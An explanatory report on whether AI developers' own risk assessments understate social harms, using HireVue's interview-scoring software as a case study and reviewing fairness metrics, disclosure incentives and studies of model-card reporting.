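# Independent Evaluation of AI Developers' Own Risk Assessments of Social Harms

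## What developers assess and who can check it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually judge for themselves whether those systems will harm people. Before a release, their staff run tests, decide whether the results are good enough, and often publish a summary. Some of the risks they look for are social harms, such as unfair decisions, demeaning portrayals, worse service, loss of privacy and similar effects on people or groups. A risk assessment by the organisation that built the system is called a self-assessment, or first-party assessment. Customers, regulators and the public rely on these assessments because most of them never test the system themselves. It is therefore important to know how reliable the assessments are, whether they tend to understate harm to less powerful groups, and whether outsiders can correct the errors.

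### A hiring screener, step by step

HireVue sells employers software that scores job interviews. Candidates record their answers on video. Third-party software transcribes the answers, a language model converts the text into numbers, and a scoring model uses those numbers to rate a competency such as teamwork. The software does not use faces or tone of voice. To train it, about 60 people rated recorded answers on a five-level scale, with two or three raters per answer. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement*, which the company wrote with an advisory firm and lawyers, describes how it checks the product.

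There is no single agreed procedure for such a check. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a five-stage procedure for audits inside a company: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The account below divides the same work into eight steps because a harm can be missed at each one.

HireVue assesses its software, but the employer makes the hiring decision, and candidates who want to challenge that decision must go to the employer. The employer also rules on disabled candidates' requests for a different form of test, which HireVue describes as outside its control. European data protection law similarly distinguishes the company that processes data from the company that decides what to do with it, so the boundary is not arbitrary. But some harms arise from how the employer uses the software. If recruiters only look at candidates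 in the top tier of scores, the score in effect determines who is rejected, and neither company may have assessed that.

**Listing the harms.** HireVue discusses risks including built-in bias, low scores for exceptional candidates who give unusual answers, and tests that some disabled people cannot take. Assessors have to turn any such list into something they can measure. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "impacts", which assessors measure, from "harms", which people experience. Environmental assessors, for example, measure pollutants in a river, while the harm is illness among people who drink from it. For a hiring screener, the impact is usually a gap in pass rates, while the harm might be months without work. Assessors tend to leave out harms that have no convenient proxy.

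**Choosing the groups.** HireVue checks for differences by gender, age, and race or ethnicity. Its list of people the product might affect is longer and includes candidates with atypical speech, autistic candidates and those with disabilities. The company has consulted organisations that represent some of these groups and has published research on autistic candidates who played its assessment games. Both are useful, but neither is a test that every model must pass.

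Results for the groups on the list can hide disparities between intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more traits at once. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and the screener passes 60 white women, 40 white men, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. Men and women pass at the same rate, 50%, as do Black and white applicants, yet Black women pass at only two-thirds the rate of white women. A developer who checks sex and race separately would miss this gap.

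**Choosing the tests and measures.** HireVue compares the groups' pass rates. It also uses Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, and Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. To measure accuracy, it compares the software's scores with those of human raters. Across 99,411 rated answers, the average correlation was 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Because accuracy is measured against the raters, if they undervalue some way of speaking, software that copies them will still look accurate. HireVue partly guards against this by training its models both to match the raters and to reduce score differences between groups, but this only helps groups for which it has data.

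Every HireVue model must pass all the company's adverse impact tests and still identify the relevant competencies satisfactorily. When a model fails, staff look for inputs that contribute little to performance and are closely tied to a characteristic such as ethnicity. HireVue's *AI Ethical Principles* describe removing the features that may cause bias, retraining and retesting the model, and repeating these steps. How demanding this rule is in practice depends on the test thresholds and on whether the retest uses fresh data. A team that adjusts a model until it passes on one sample may have fitted the model to that sample.

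Combining results into an average or a range can hide differences between groups. HireVue tested its transcription supplier and found that it got 7–10% of words wrong across White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with 15–30% for rival services, so the choice of supplier probably helped everyone. But the 7–10% range could mean that error rates were nearly equal, or that the software misheard one group's words over 40% more often than another's. Disaggregated results, reported separately for each group, job or setting, would show which is true.

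The same thing can happen with answers that the software never scores. When it detects too little speech, it passes the answer to a human, which HireVue says happens to a small proportion of candidates. Those candidates could still include a large share of the people with a speech impairment.

**Deciding on release.** At HireVue, each project's psychologist and the data scientist who builds the models are responsible for ensuring that there is no significant adverse impact. Executives, the chief executive and the board sit above them. Metcalf and colleagues would call the company both the actor, which gives an account of its product, and the forum, which judges that account. This arrangement may bias the result, for reasons the next section discusses. Checks are also needed after release, since applicants change. HireVue repeats its checks on live systems, usually yearly, but it needs customers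 to supply candidates' demographic data. If a customer supplies none, a harm that appears only after launch can go unmeasured.

**Deciding what to publish.** HireVue concludes that bias in its product will be "more of a perceived than actual risk", especially compared with hiring by humans alone. The comparison is fair, since human interviewers are the realistic alternative and are often biased themselves. But a screener can be fairer than the average recruiter and still treat some group badly, so the conclusion depends partly on the choice of baseline. Readers cannot recompute such a conclusion without the pass rates for each group and job.

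### The documents

Developers of general-purpose AI models tend to publish their assessments as model cards or system cards, which report how they tested a model or system and what risks they found. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use "model" for the component on its own and "system" for a model placed in an application in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. For example, a hiring screener is a system that combines a language model with questions, scores and reports to recruiters. People deciding whether to adopt a product commonly rely on the results in the card instead of running their own tests.

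The writer of an impact assessment estimates what a project will change, compared with what would happen without it, ideally early enough to alter the plan. A card, by contrast, usually accompanies a product that its developer has already decided to release. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an impact assessment produces accountability only if its writer must submit it to someone with the power to demand changes.

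### Kinds of social harm

*Unfair allocation* occurs when a system helps to deny people a job, loan, flat or other good on unfair grounds. For example, a hiring screener might reject older applicants more often than equally capable younger ones.

*Demeaning portrayal*, which researchers also call representational harm, is harm done by what a system expresses about a group. An example would be an image generator that draws criminals with dark skin unless the user asks otherwise. The picture can do damage even if nobody loses a job or a loan, and the people it demeans may never have used the product.

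*Worse performance for some groups* means the system works less well for them, as when dictation software mistranscribes people with a regional accent. Reuel and colleagues list this separately from representational harm because it concerns unequal outcomes rather than biased associations. But one kind of harm can easily lead to another. If a screening tool mistranscribes a candidate's speech and then scores the garbled text, the performance gap leads to an unfair allocation.

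Reuel and colleagues' full list has seven categories: biased portrayal, unequal performance, sensitive content such as hate speech, privacy, environmental impact, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Unfair hiring is not a separate category. The list covers properties that a developer can often test before anyone has decided what the model is for, whereas unfair hiring can occur only once the model is used in hiring. A model card could therefore cover every category without showing how the model will behave when screening job applicants.

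### Impact ratio and false negative rate

The commonest measure of unfair allocation in hiring is the impact ratio. For each group, divide the number of people selected by the number who applied. That is the group's selection rate. Then:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

In San José State University's *4/5 Rule Example*, an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60, so the men's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. Men have the low ratio even though the employer selected more men than women.

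In the US, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted the "four-fifths rule" in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is more flexible than HireVue suggests when it describes it as mandated. A smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if it is based on very few applicants. An employer can also defend a low ratio by showing that the procedure serves a necessary business purpose. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains that this defence fails if the plaintiff can point to an alternative that would do the same job with less disparate impact.

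Under the guidelines, employers should keep records by sex and by a short list of racial and ethnic groups. The guidelines do not cover age or disability discrimination, which fall under separate laws. Under their "bottom line" rule, if the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine its parts. A screener that disadvantages one group can therefore go unexamined if a later interview favours the same group.

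The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off, so a screener can pass the test at one cut-off and fail it at another. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, which statisticians conventionally call a small difference. If the employer passes the top half of the higher-scoring group, about 42% of the other group pass, and the ratio is 0.84. If the employer passes only the top tenth, about 6.9% of the other group pass, and the ratio drops to 0.69. HireVue writes that small score differences are likely to yield "highly similar passing rates", which is roughly right for cut-offs near the middle of the curve but less accurate for higher ones.

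The official standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. In July, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules. The EEOC has moved to rescind them and sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Title VII. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over disparate impact. Auditors can keep using the four-fifths ratio whatever happens to the guidelines, because calculating it takes only arithmetic.

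What the ratio leaves out is whether the system picked the right people. For that one needs the false negative rate:

false negative rate = suitable candidates whom the system rejects ÷ all suitable candidates

Suppose a screener selects 40 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and everyone selected is suitable. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if group A had 40 suitable applicants and group B had 60, the false negative rate is zero for A and one-third for B. Calculating these rates requires knowing which applicants were suitable, and employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

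The false negative rate of a hateful-text filter is the share of hateful text that it lets through. For a self-assessment, it is the share of real harms that the developer missed or marked as absent. This share would show most directly whether the developer underestimated harms, but it is the hardest to obtain because it requires a list of real harms from a source other than the developer.

### Two meanings of "minority"

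A *social minority* is a group that shares a trait such as ethnicity, gender or disability and is outnumbered or has less power. Women are about half of the population, but they can be a social minority where they hold less power than men.

A *minority judgement* is a view that fewer than half of the people asked hold, whoever they are. If three of ten raters find a joke demeaning, those three hold the minority judgement. They might all be disabled women, or they might have nothing in common except that opinion. Members of a social minority also disagree among themselves, and on a panel made up mostly of women, the majority view may be one that most women share.

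Failing to recruit raters from a social minority and discarding their dissent are different problems that need different remedies. Recruiting more of these raters does not protect a minority judgement if the developer then takes a majority vote, and preserving every dissent does not help a group from which the developer recruited nobody. HireVue re-scored or removed answers on which its raters differed widely. This is ordinary practice for getting consistent training data, but it discards some disagreement without establishing whether the dissenting rater had noticed something.

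### Who assesses, and what they check

HireVue's own staff carry out first-party assessments. The company has also commissioned outside experts to examine its algorithms, psychological methods and procedures, and it refers to "third-party" audits. In this report, commissioned reviews are second-party assessments, because the developer hires the reviewers and sets their terms. Third-party assessments are done by a body that the developer neither controls nor pays directly, such as a regulator or a university group with its own funding.

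An audit is a systematic check of a system, or of claims about it, against a stated standard, and any of these parties might attempt one. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that an internal audit has value for accountability only if the unit that does it has some power and independence. When a product team checks its own product, Diakopoulos considers "evaluation" or "assurance" a better word.

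More independent assessors tend to have less access. Raji and colleagues observe that external auditors can typically send inputs to a system and look at the outputs, but cannot see training data or intermediate models, which companies often protect as trade secrets. Internal auditors can see both, and can act before launch, when the company can still change or abandon the product. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside study of the social network's recommendation software, was based on only part of the code. It notes that the five-stage method of Raji and colleagues assumes cooperation from the company's engineers, which outsiders do not have. A second-party assessor may get that cooperation, but the developer then decides which questions are in scope.

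Access also determines what an outsider can check. A researcher can check a screening system using only its outputs, for example by submitting matched applications and comparing the scores. Checking the developer's assessment of that system requires seeing which groups the developer tested, what data and thresholds it used, and what happened to the models that failed. The two checks can reach different results, because a system may be fair even if its assessment was careless, and a careful assessment may miss a harm that nobody thought to list.

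To show that a developer underestimated a harm, an outsider needs the developer's own estimate and an independent measurement of the same harm, for the same version of the system, the same group and a comparable setting. Finding the harm is not enough, because the developer may have also found it, reported it and released the product anyway, which is a different failing.

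## Why self-assessment might understate harm

There are four arguments that developers will tend to understate the social harm their systems do. They concern developers' profits, their legal exposure, how similar their staff are to one another, and the measures their assessors use. Any one of these arguments could be true without the others, and each would call for a different remedy.

### The incentive argument

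A developer earns money by releasing a product and loses money by delaying or abandoning one, but much of the harm falls on other people. Employers pay for HireVue's screening, for example, while a faulty screener would harm the candidates it wrongly rejected. Assessment also involves judgement calls, such as how large a gap is acceptable or whether a bad result was a fluke. If staff settle enough of these calls in favour of release, even unintentionally, they will underestimate the risk.

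In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) build an economic model around the first two premises. In their basic model, households pay less for an AI product if they expect it to harm them, so the developer bears some of the cost of that harm. But harm to other people doesn't lower what households will pay, so the developer has too little reason to test for such harm or to hold the product back.

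This explains why a developer might knowingly release a harmful product, which is different from underestimating the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues do assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society, but they do not test this assumption.

The premise that financial interest biases judgement therefore needs other support. Advocates of outside evaluation mostly argue by analogy. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares AI developers' self-evaluations to companies auditing their own accounts, though it acknowledges that many of these evaluations are sophisticated and transparent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that companies "checking their own homework" have a patchy record in other industries. The analogies are reasonable, but some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate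 AI, so they also have an interest in the conclusion. The section on third-party audits describes an experiment on who pays auditors, which provides more direct evidence.

The best objection is that developers can also lose money when their products harm other people. Job candidates can sue, and an employer that faces discrimination claims over a screening tool will probably stop buying it. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to a case of voluntary caution, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before deploying it more widely. But developers face less pressure when people can't tell that a product has harmed them. Anyone insulted by a chatbot can save the reply, while a rejected candidate rarely learns how the software scored everyone else. The objection is therefore weaker for hiring tools than for products whose failures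 are easy to see.

### The liability argument

A developer might find that its screening tool passes older applicants at a lower rate. Plaintiffs, regulators and competitors could use that finding against the developer if it were published, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a silent developer found a problem or never looked. The developer therefore has a reason to publish good results and withhold bad ones. Withholding them also carries some risk because, as Metcalf and colleagues note, litigants can obtain a company's impact assessments through the courts, so a cautious developer has a reason not to run the test at all.

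One objection is that outsiders will be suspicious of firms that don't publish their results. Suppose that every firm has tested its product, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that everyone knows this. If only firms above 0.9 publish, outsiders will assume that silent firms average 0.45, so a firm at 0.6 would do better by publishing. Once every firm above 0.45 publishes, the silent average drops to about 0.23, and more firms publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until even the worst firms have nothing to gain from silence.

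The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops before all firms disclose their results if outsiders are unsure whether a firm has any. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Their model is about companies and investors, so it can illustrate how AI developers might withhold results but is not evidence that they do.

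This version follows Smith's derivation in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, with quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Outsiders think the firm has test results with probability p. A firm with results either publishes them truthfully or stays silent, and a firm without results cannot prove it has none. Every firm wants outsiders to rate its product as highly as possible.

Let x be the quality below which a firm with results stays silent. When outsiders see silence, there are two possibilities:

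- The firm has no results. This has probability 1−p, and the product's expected quality is 1/2.
- The firm has results below x. This has probability p·x, and the expected quality is x/2.

Outsiders' estimate is the weighted average of the two:

estimate after silence = [(1−p)/2 + p·x²/2] ÷ [(1−p) + p·x]

A firm whose quality is exactly x gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal x. Rearranging gives:

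p·x²/2 + (1−p)x − (1−p)/2 = 0

If p = 0.5, x is about 0.41. Out of 100 firms, 50 have no results to disclose, and about 21 of the other 50 withhold results below 0.41. The average quality of these 71 silent firms is 0.41, but the 21 withholding results average only 0.21, so silence roughly doubles their apparent quality.

If p = 0.9, x falls to about 0.24, so a firm with results hides them 24% of the time instead of 41%, because outsiders are more confident that it ran tests. Silence also becomes more informative, since about 68% of silent firms are hiding bad results, compared with 29% before. This suggests that requiring developers to disclose which tests they ran, even without the results, would pressure them to publish the results too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a related rule that would let evaluators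 report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

The model may understate or overstate how much bad news firms withhold. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback, so firms may gain more from silence than the model implies. However, Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid being sued for concealment. Some silence also has an innocent explanation. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential.

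Penalties for concealment may not make developers disclose more. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if someone discovers that it withheld information. Over a wide range of assumptions, higher damages lead sellers to disclose less. Buyers expect compensation if they overpay, so they offer more for a product when the seller discloses nothing, which makes withholding information more attractive. The result may not apply to social harms, because the people harmed are often not the buyers.

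A firm can also avoid bad results by not testing. In Matthews and Postlewaite's model (*Quality Testing and Disclosure*, 1985), sellers decline to test only if the law requires them to disclose what they learn. *The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but discourages firms from looking for information. A law that requires developers to publish their findings might therefore also have to require them to test.

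### The blind-spot argument

Even a developer that wants to find every harm can only test for those its staff think of. If the staff have similar backgrounds, they may all miss the same ones. They may also assume that most people share their views about what is harmful, and so see no need to ask anyone else. In effect, a harm that nobody lists counts as zero, so these omissions always lower the estimate of total harm.

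The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people agree with us. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes the original 1977 study, in which Ross and colleagues gave participants a short story that ended in a choice. Participants estimated how many of their peers would choose each option, then said what they would do themselves. People on both sides tended to think their own choice was more common. A 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests found a moderate effect. A 2024 study found that lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites also project their own views onto the public.

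Developers who judge harm by their own reactions would not necessarily understate it. A developer who is unusually sensitive to offence would overestimate how many people object to an output. Developers would tend to understate harm if they worry less than the people affected, and *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) does find that AI practitioners are more optimistic about the technology than the public. Some projection is reasonable, because one's own reaction is evidence of how others will react, but it is weak evidence, and relying on it is a mistake when a survey would give a better answer.

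The usual remedy is a more diverse team. Practitioners interviewed for *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) and *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) say that such teams notice more problems, but that is opinion. The best objection comes from *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), a field experiment in which about 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from biographical details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers randomly gave some engineers a representative training sample and others a skewed one. Some of those with skewed data also received a reminder about bias, either alone or with a short technical guide to correcting it. To test for discrimination, the researchers changed only an applicant's gender and compared the predictions.

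Cowgill and colleagues found that most of the bias came from the skewed data. They found no evidence that women or engineers from ethnic minorities wrote less biased programs, although only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. But engineers from the same demographic group, especially men, tended to make the same errors, so averaging a man's program with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's.

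This supports the premise that similar people share errors, but it undermines the idea that a member of a disadvantaged group will reliably spot bias, because the benefit came from combining people whose errors differed. The engineers were also predicting test scores, not listing harms, and personal experience may matter more for noticing a demeaning caption than for correcting a skewed sample.

### The proxy argument

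Assessors measure "impacts", such as a gap in pass rates, because they usually cannot measure the harms themselves. A developer that chooses which impacts to measure can pass its own tests while people are still being harmed. Metcalf and colleagues connect this to "legal endogeneity", in which organisations come to define for themselves what a law requires of them. Developers also tend to choose what is easy to measure. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that critics have accused HireVue, Twitter and Facebook of concentrating on fairness while drawing attention away from harder questions, such as privacy, misinformation and whether the product works at all.

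In Metcalf and colleagues' most striking example, a second-party assessment, Facebook partnered with the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Critics had accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants worked from an international list of rights and recorded impacts on security, privacy and freedom of expression. One was that accounts inciting violence "may not be identified and removed". According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants' report did not mention the refugee crisis. Facebook removed a number of military-linked accounts after the assessment and public pressure, so the assessment may have done some good even though it left out the worst of the harm.

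A proxy can also be built into the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The software predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will put the child in foster care. Both outcomes are other people's decisions rather than abuse itself. An assessor who checks the predictions against these outcomes could find them accurate even if the software misses abused children whom nobody reports, or overstates the danger to children whose neighbours complain often.

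A developer might respond by looking for harms outside its list, but it then faces what Metcalf and colleagues call the "assessor's regress". It carries out an assessment to find the harms, but it cannot tell whether that assessment was adequate without knowing which harms exist, which requires another assessment. Metcalf and colleagues think this can end only when developers, regulators, independent investigators and affected people agree that the list is adequate, and someone has the authority to demand changes.

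The main objection is that outsiders need proxies too. A regulator that calculates impact ratios will miss the months of unemployment that rejected applicants may face, just as HireVue would. Proxies can also exaggerate harm, as when a low impact ratio in a small sample is due to chance. Reliance on proxies therefore counts against self-assessment only where developers choose more convenient proxies than outsiders would.

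### The case for self-assessment

Developers know their systems best and have access that outsiders lack, so they can fix a problem before launch. Regulators can demand an evaluation, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* says they rarely have the expertise to design one. Despite their criticisms, Metcalf and colleagues consider self-study "certainly preferable to no study".

The threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to look for harm. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers are trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, which would make companies pay more of the damages themselves. But the threat mainly encourages developers to look for harms that the law recognises. Metcalf and colleagues observe that fairness research in the US has concentrated on the groups protected by Title VII, partly because companies want to limit their liability.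 A developer may therefore look carefully for harms related to race and sex but neglect those related to accent or social class.

Developers may even overstate some risks. An unnecessary warning usually does them little harm, while omitting a necessary one can lose them a lawsuit. Good news can also attract competitors, and Smith describes models in which an established firm withholds it to discourage others from entering the market. A developer that wants to look responsible might also emphasize risks it has already dealt with.

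### What each argument predicts

Who will find the missing harms depends on which argument is right. If money is the problem, an independent assessor should find more than the developer does, even with the same training and methods. If shared blind spots are the problem, that assessor will miss much the same harms, and asking the people affected would help more. If the proxies are the problem, both approaches could miss harms until someone measures what happens to people after release.

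| Argument | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Developers' errors favour release, especially for harms to people who are not customers | Independent assessors with the same access reach the same conclusions |
| Liability | Published results look better than internal ones, and developers publish more when outsiders know which tests they ran | Developers regularly publish bad results for specific groups |
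| Blind spots | Developers miss harms that affected people readily name, and overestimate how many people agree with them | Mixed teams and affected people add little to the developer's list |
| Proxies | Systems pass standard tests but harm people in use, whoever ran the tests | Test results closely match the harm that people experience |
| Case for self-assessment | Developers find most serious harms first, and overstate risks about as often as they understate them | Outsiders keep finding serious harms that developers missed or rated as minor |

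## What developers publish about social harms

If the liability argument is right, developers should publish least about the harms that could embarrass them or land them in court. Their model cards and release reports can only partly test this, because a developer that publishes no estimate of a harm hasn't necessarily underestimated it.

### What 186 release reports contain

Reuel and colleagues made the most detailed count. Between July and October 2025, they gathered 186 reports that developers had published alongside new general-purpose models, including technical papers, model cards and blog posts. They also gathered 248 later sources, of which 211 came from third parties and 17 from developers writing about their own models. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models. They count a test by a rival company as third-party, so some of these evaluators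 are not disinterested.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored how much detail the sources gave about the seven kinds of social impact:

- 0: nothing, or only generic remarks
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- 2: a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little explanation of the method
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result or repeat the test

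A report could earn 1 point for environmental and financial costs by naming hardware from which others could estimate those costs. Two volunteers independently scored 390 items, and their scores matched exactly 85% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time.

Developers' average score was 0.77, and third parties' was 2.64. As the table shows, the developers' average is low mainly because some of their reports don't address the topic at all. The table's third column is calculated from the study's averages and its counts of those reports.

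| Kind of impact | Release reports with no information | Average detail in the reports that cover it | Number of third-party scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased portrayal | 67% | 2.1 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 2.0 | 386 |
| Environmental impact | 59% | 1.6 | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 1.6 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 1.2 | 164 |
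| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 1.5 | 0 |

Two-thirds of release reports had nothing on bias, but most of the rest gave concrete results. For their coverage of bias, Google's release reports averaged 2.0, OpenAI's 1.47 and Anthropic's 1.22, while Alibaba's and xAI's scored 0.

### How much of the gap is real

The developers' overall average of 0.77 probably includes studies they published about their own models after release, because release reports alone averaged about 0.56. By sector, those reports averaged 0.77 for academia, 0.56 for industry, 0.56 for non-profits and 0.36 for government bodies, but academia produced only 8 of the 186. The later scores make up about 13% of the developers' total, so they would have to average roughly 2 to raise the overall figure to 0.77. Developers came much closer to the third parties' 2.64 when they wrote a separate study instead of a release report.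 Some of the gap therefore reflects the type of document rather than who wrote it.

The way the researchers found third-party papers widens the gap further. They searched for terms such as "stereotype", "toxic" and "carbon", and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A paper on stereotypes is in the sample because it studies stereotypes, so it will nearly always score well on bias, and it doesn't get a 0 for omitting privacy. A release report, however, gets a score in all seven categories. If a university and a developer each publish only a bias test that scores 3, the university averages 3, while the developer averages 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, because its other six categories score 0.

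A fairer comparison counts only the categories that a release report covers. This raises the developers' average from 0.56 to 1.70 and closes a little over half of the gap with third parties. The remaining gap is large, though peer review probably explains some of it, since reviewers tend to reject papers that don't describe their methods.

Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the year, the type of organisation and whether the model's weights were open. Developers' odds of getting a higher score were between 9 and 106 times lower than third parties', depending on the category. But the regression uses the same sample, so it can't correct for how papers were selected. The paper describes the difference as holding in all seven categories, which overstates the result because labour had no third-party scores and its estimate is close to zero with very wide uncertainty.

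Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the scale measures how detailed the description of an evaluation is, not whether the evaluation is sound. A full description of a bad benchmark scores a 3, while a good test that the developer sums up in one line scores at most a 2. The scale also doesn't account for who funds outside evaluators, which the section on third-party audits discusses.

Third-party evaluations also have gaps. About half of their scores concern sensitive content, and they mostly cover popular American and Chinese models. Evaluators depend on developers for some facts, such as how much data labelers earn.

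### The trend, and the reasons developers give

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs has declined. These are the average scores for release reports since 2023:

| Quarter | Reports | Bias | Environment | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 2023 Q2 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 2023 Q3 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
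| 2023 Q4 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 2024 Q1 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 2024 Q2 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 2024 Q3 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 2024 Q4 | 19 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 2025 Q1 | 14 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 2025 Q2 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2025 Q3 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Environmental reporting clearly declined, from an average of about 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The trend in bias reporting is less clear. Its yearly average fell from 0.87 in 2023 to 0.58 in 2024, then stayed level at 0.57 in 2025 because of a rebound in the third quarter, when bias reporting reached its highest level since early 2023.

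That rebound is weak evidence of better reporting, because the quarter had only 11 reports and a single report going from 0 to 3 would move the average by 0.27. The average would rise if companies that usually report on bias released several models in one quarter, even if no company had changed its habits. The earlier fall may also reflect a change in which companies were reporting, because the number of reports grew from 17 in 2022 to 74 in 2024 and the newcomers may have been less thorough.

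Comparing each company's reports over time avoids this problem. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT model and the first two Llama models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These declines are better evidence that reporting got worse, at least at some large companies.

To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people: five at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two in academia and one at a civil society organisation. A model designer at a for-profit company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and, given the political climate, "something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another company employee said that firms report nothing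 about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

These remarks fit the incentive and liability arguments quite well, as does an academic's observation that companies focus on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than bias and unequal performance do. But some interviewees gave more innocent reasons. One at a non-profit said there weren't enough researchers to do the work, and one at a company said that most categories lack meaningful tests. The academic also said that bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it. That can't be literally true, since developers do report bias benchmarks, but it is reasonable to complain that a general benchmark reveals little about a particular use.

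The interviews are suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking for explanations, which may have encouraged interviewees to see a decline. Only one interviewee said outright that their company plays down bias.

### Which risks developers mention

Developers might publish even less about other harms than they do about bias. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger and more varied set of documents: the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models, as of July 2024. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks or limitations. Nearly 53,000 of these kept the template's default text, which asks for information about risks. Only 9,668, about 2% of all cards, named a specific risk in that section. After the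 researchers removed duplicate sections, only 2,672 of the 64,116 cards remained.

The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks and sort them into seven categories. In a check on 50 risks, GPT-4o's category matched the human label 84% of the time. The researchers then sorted 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms compiled from media reports, into the same categories.

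Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 44% of developers' mentions but 27% of incidents. Malicious use, such as fraud and deepfake scams, accounted for 4% of mentions and 22% of incidents. Privacy and security made up 3% of mentions and 8% of incidents.

Bias makes up a larger share of developers' warnings than of recorded harms, which counts against a simple claim that developers ignore it. When developers write about risk at all, bias is the subject they raise most often. They more often omit misuse by other people, which Rao and colleagues suggest is hard for developers to foresee because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour.

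However, a share of mentions doesn't measure how seriously developers take a risk. Technical failures and limitations made up 37% of mentions, so if developers stopped writing about them, the share for bias would rise from 44% to 70% with no new mentions of bias. The shares also include duplicates, so a warning counts again each time someone copies the card. And a developer could warn on every card that a model "may be biased" and still badly underestimate the harm, because that warning doesn't specify how biased the model is or against whom.

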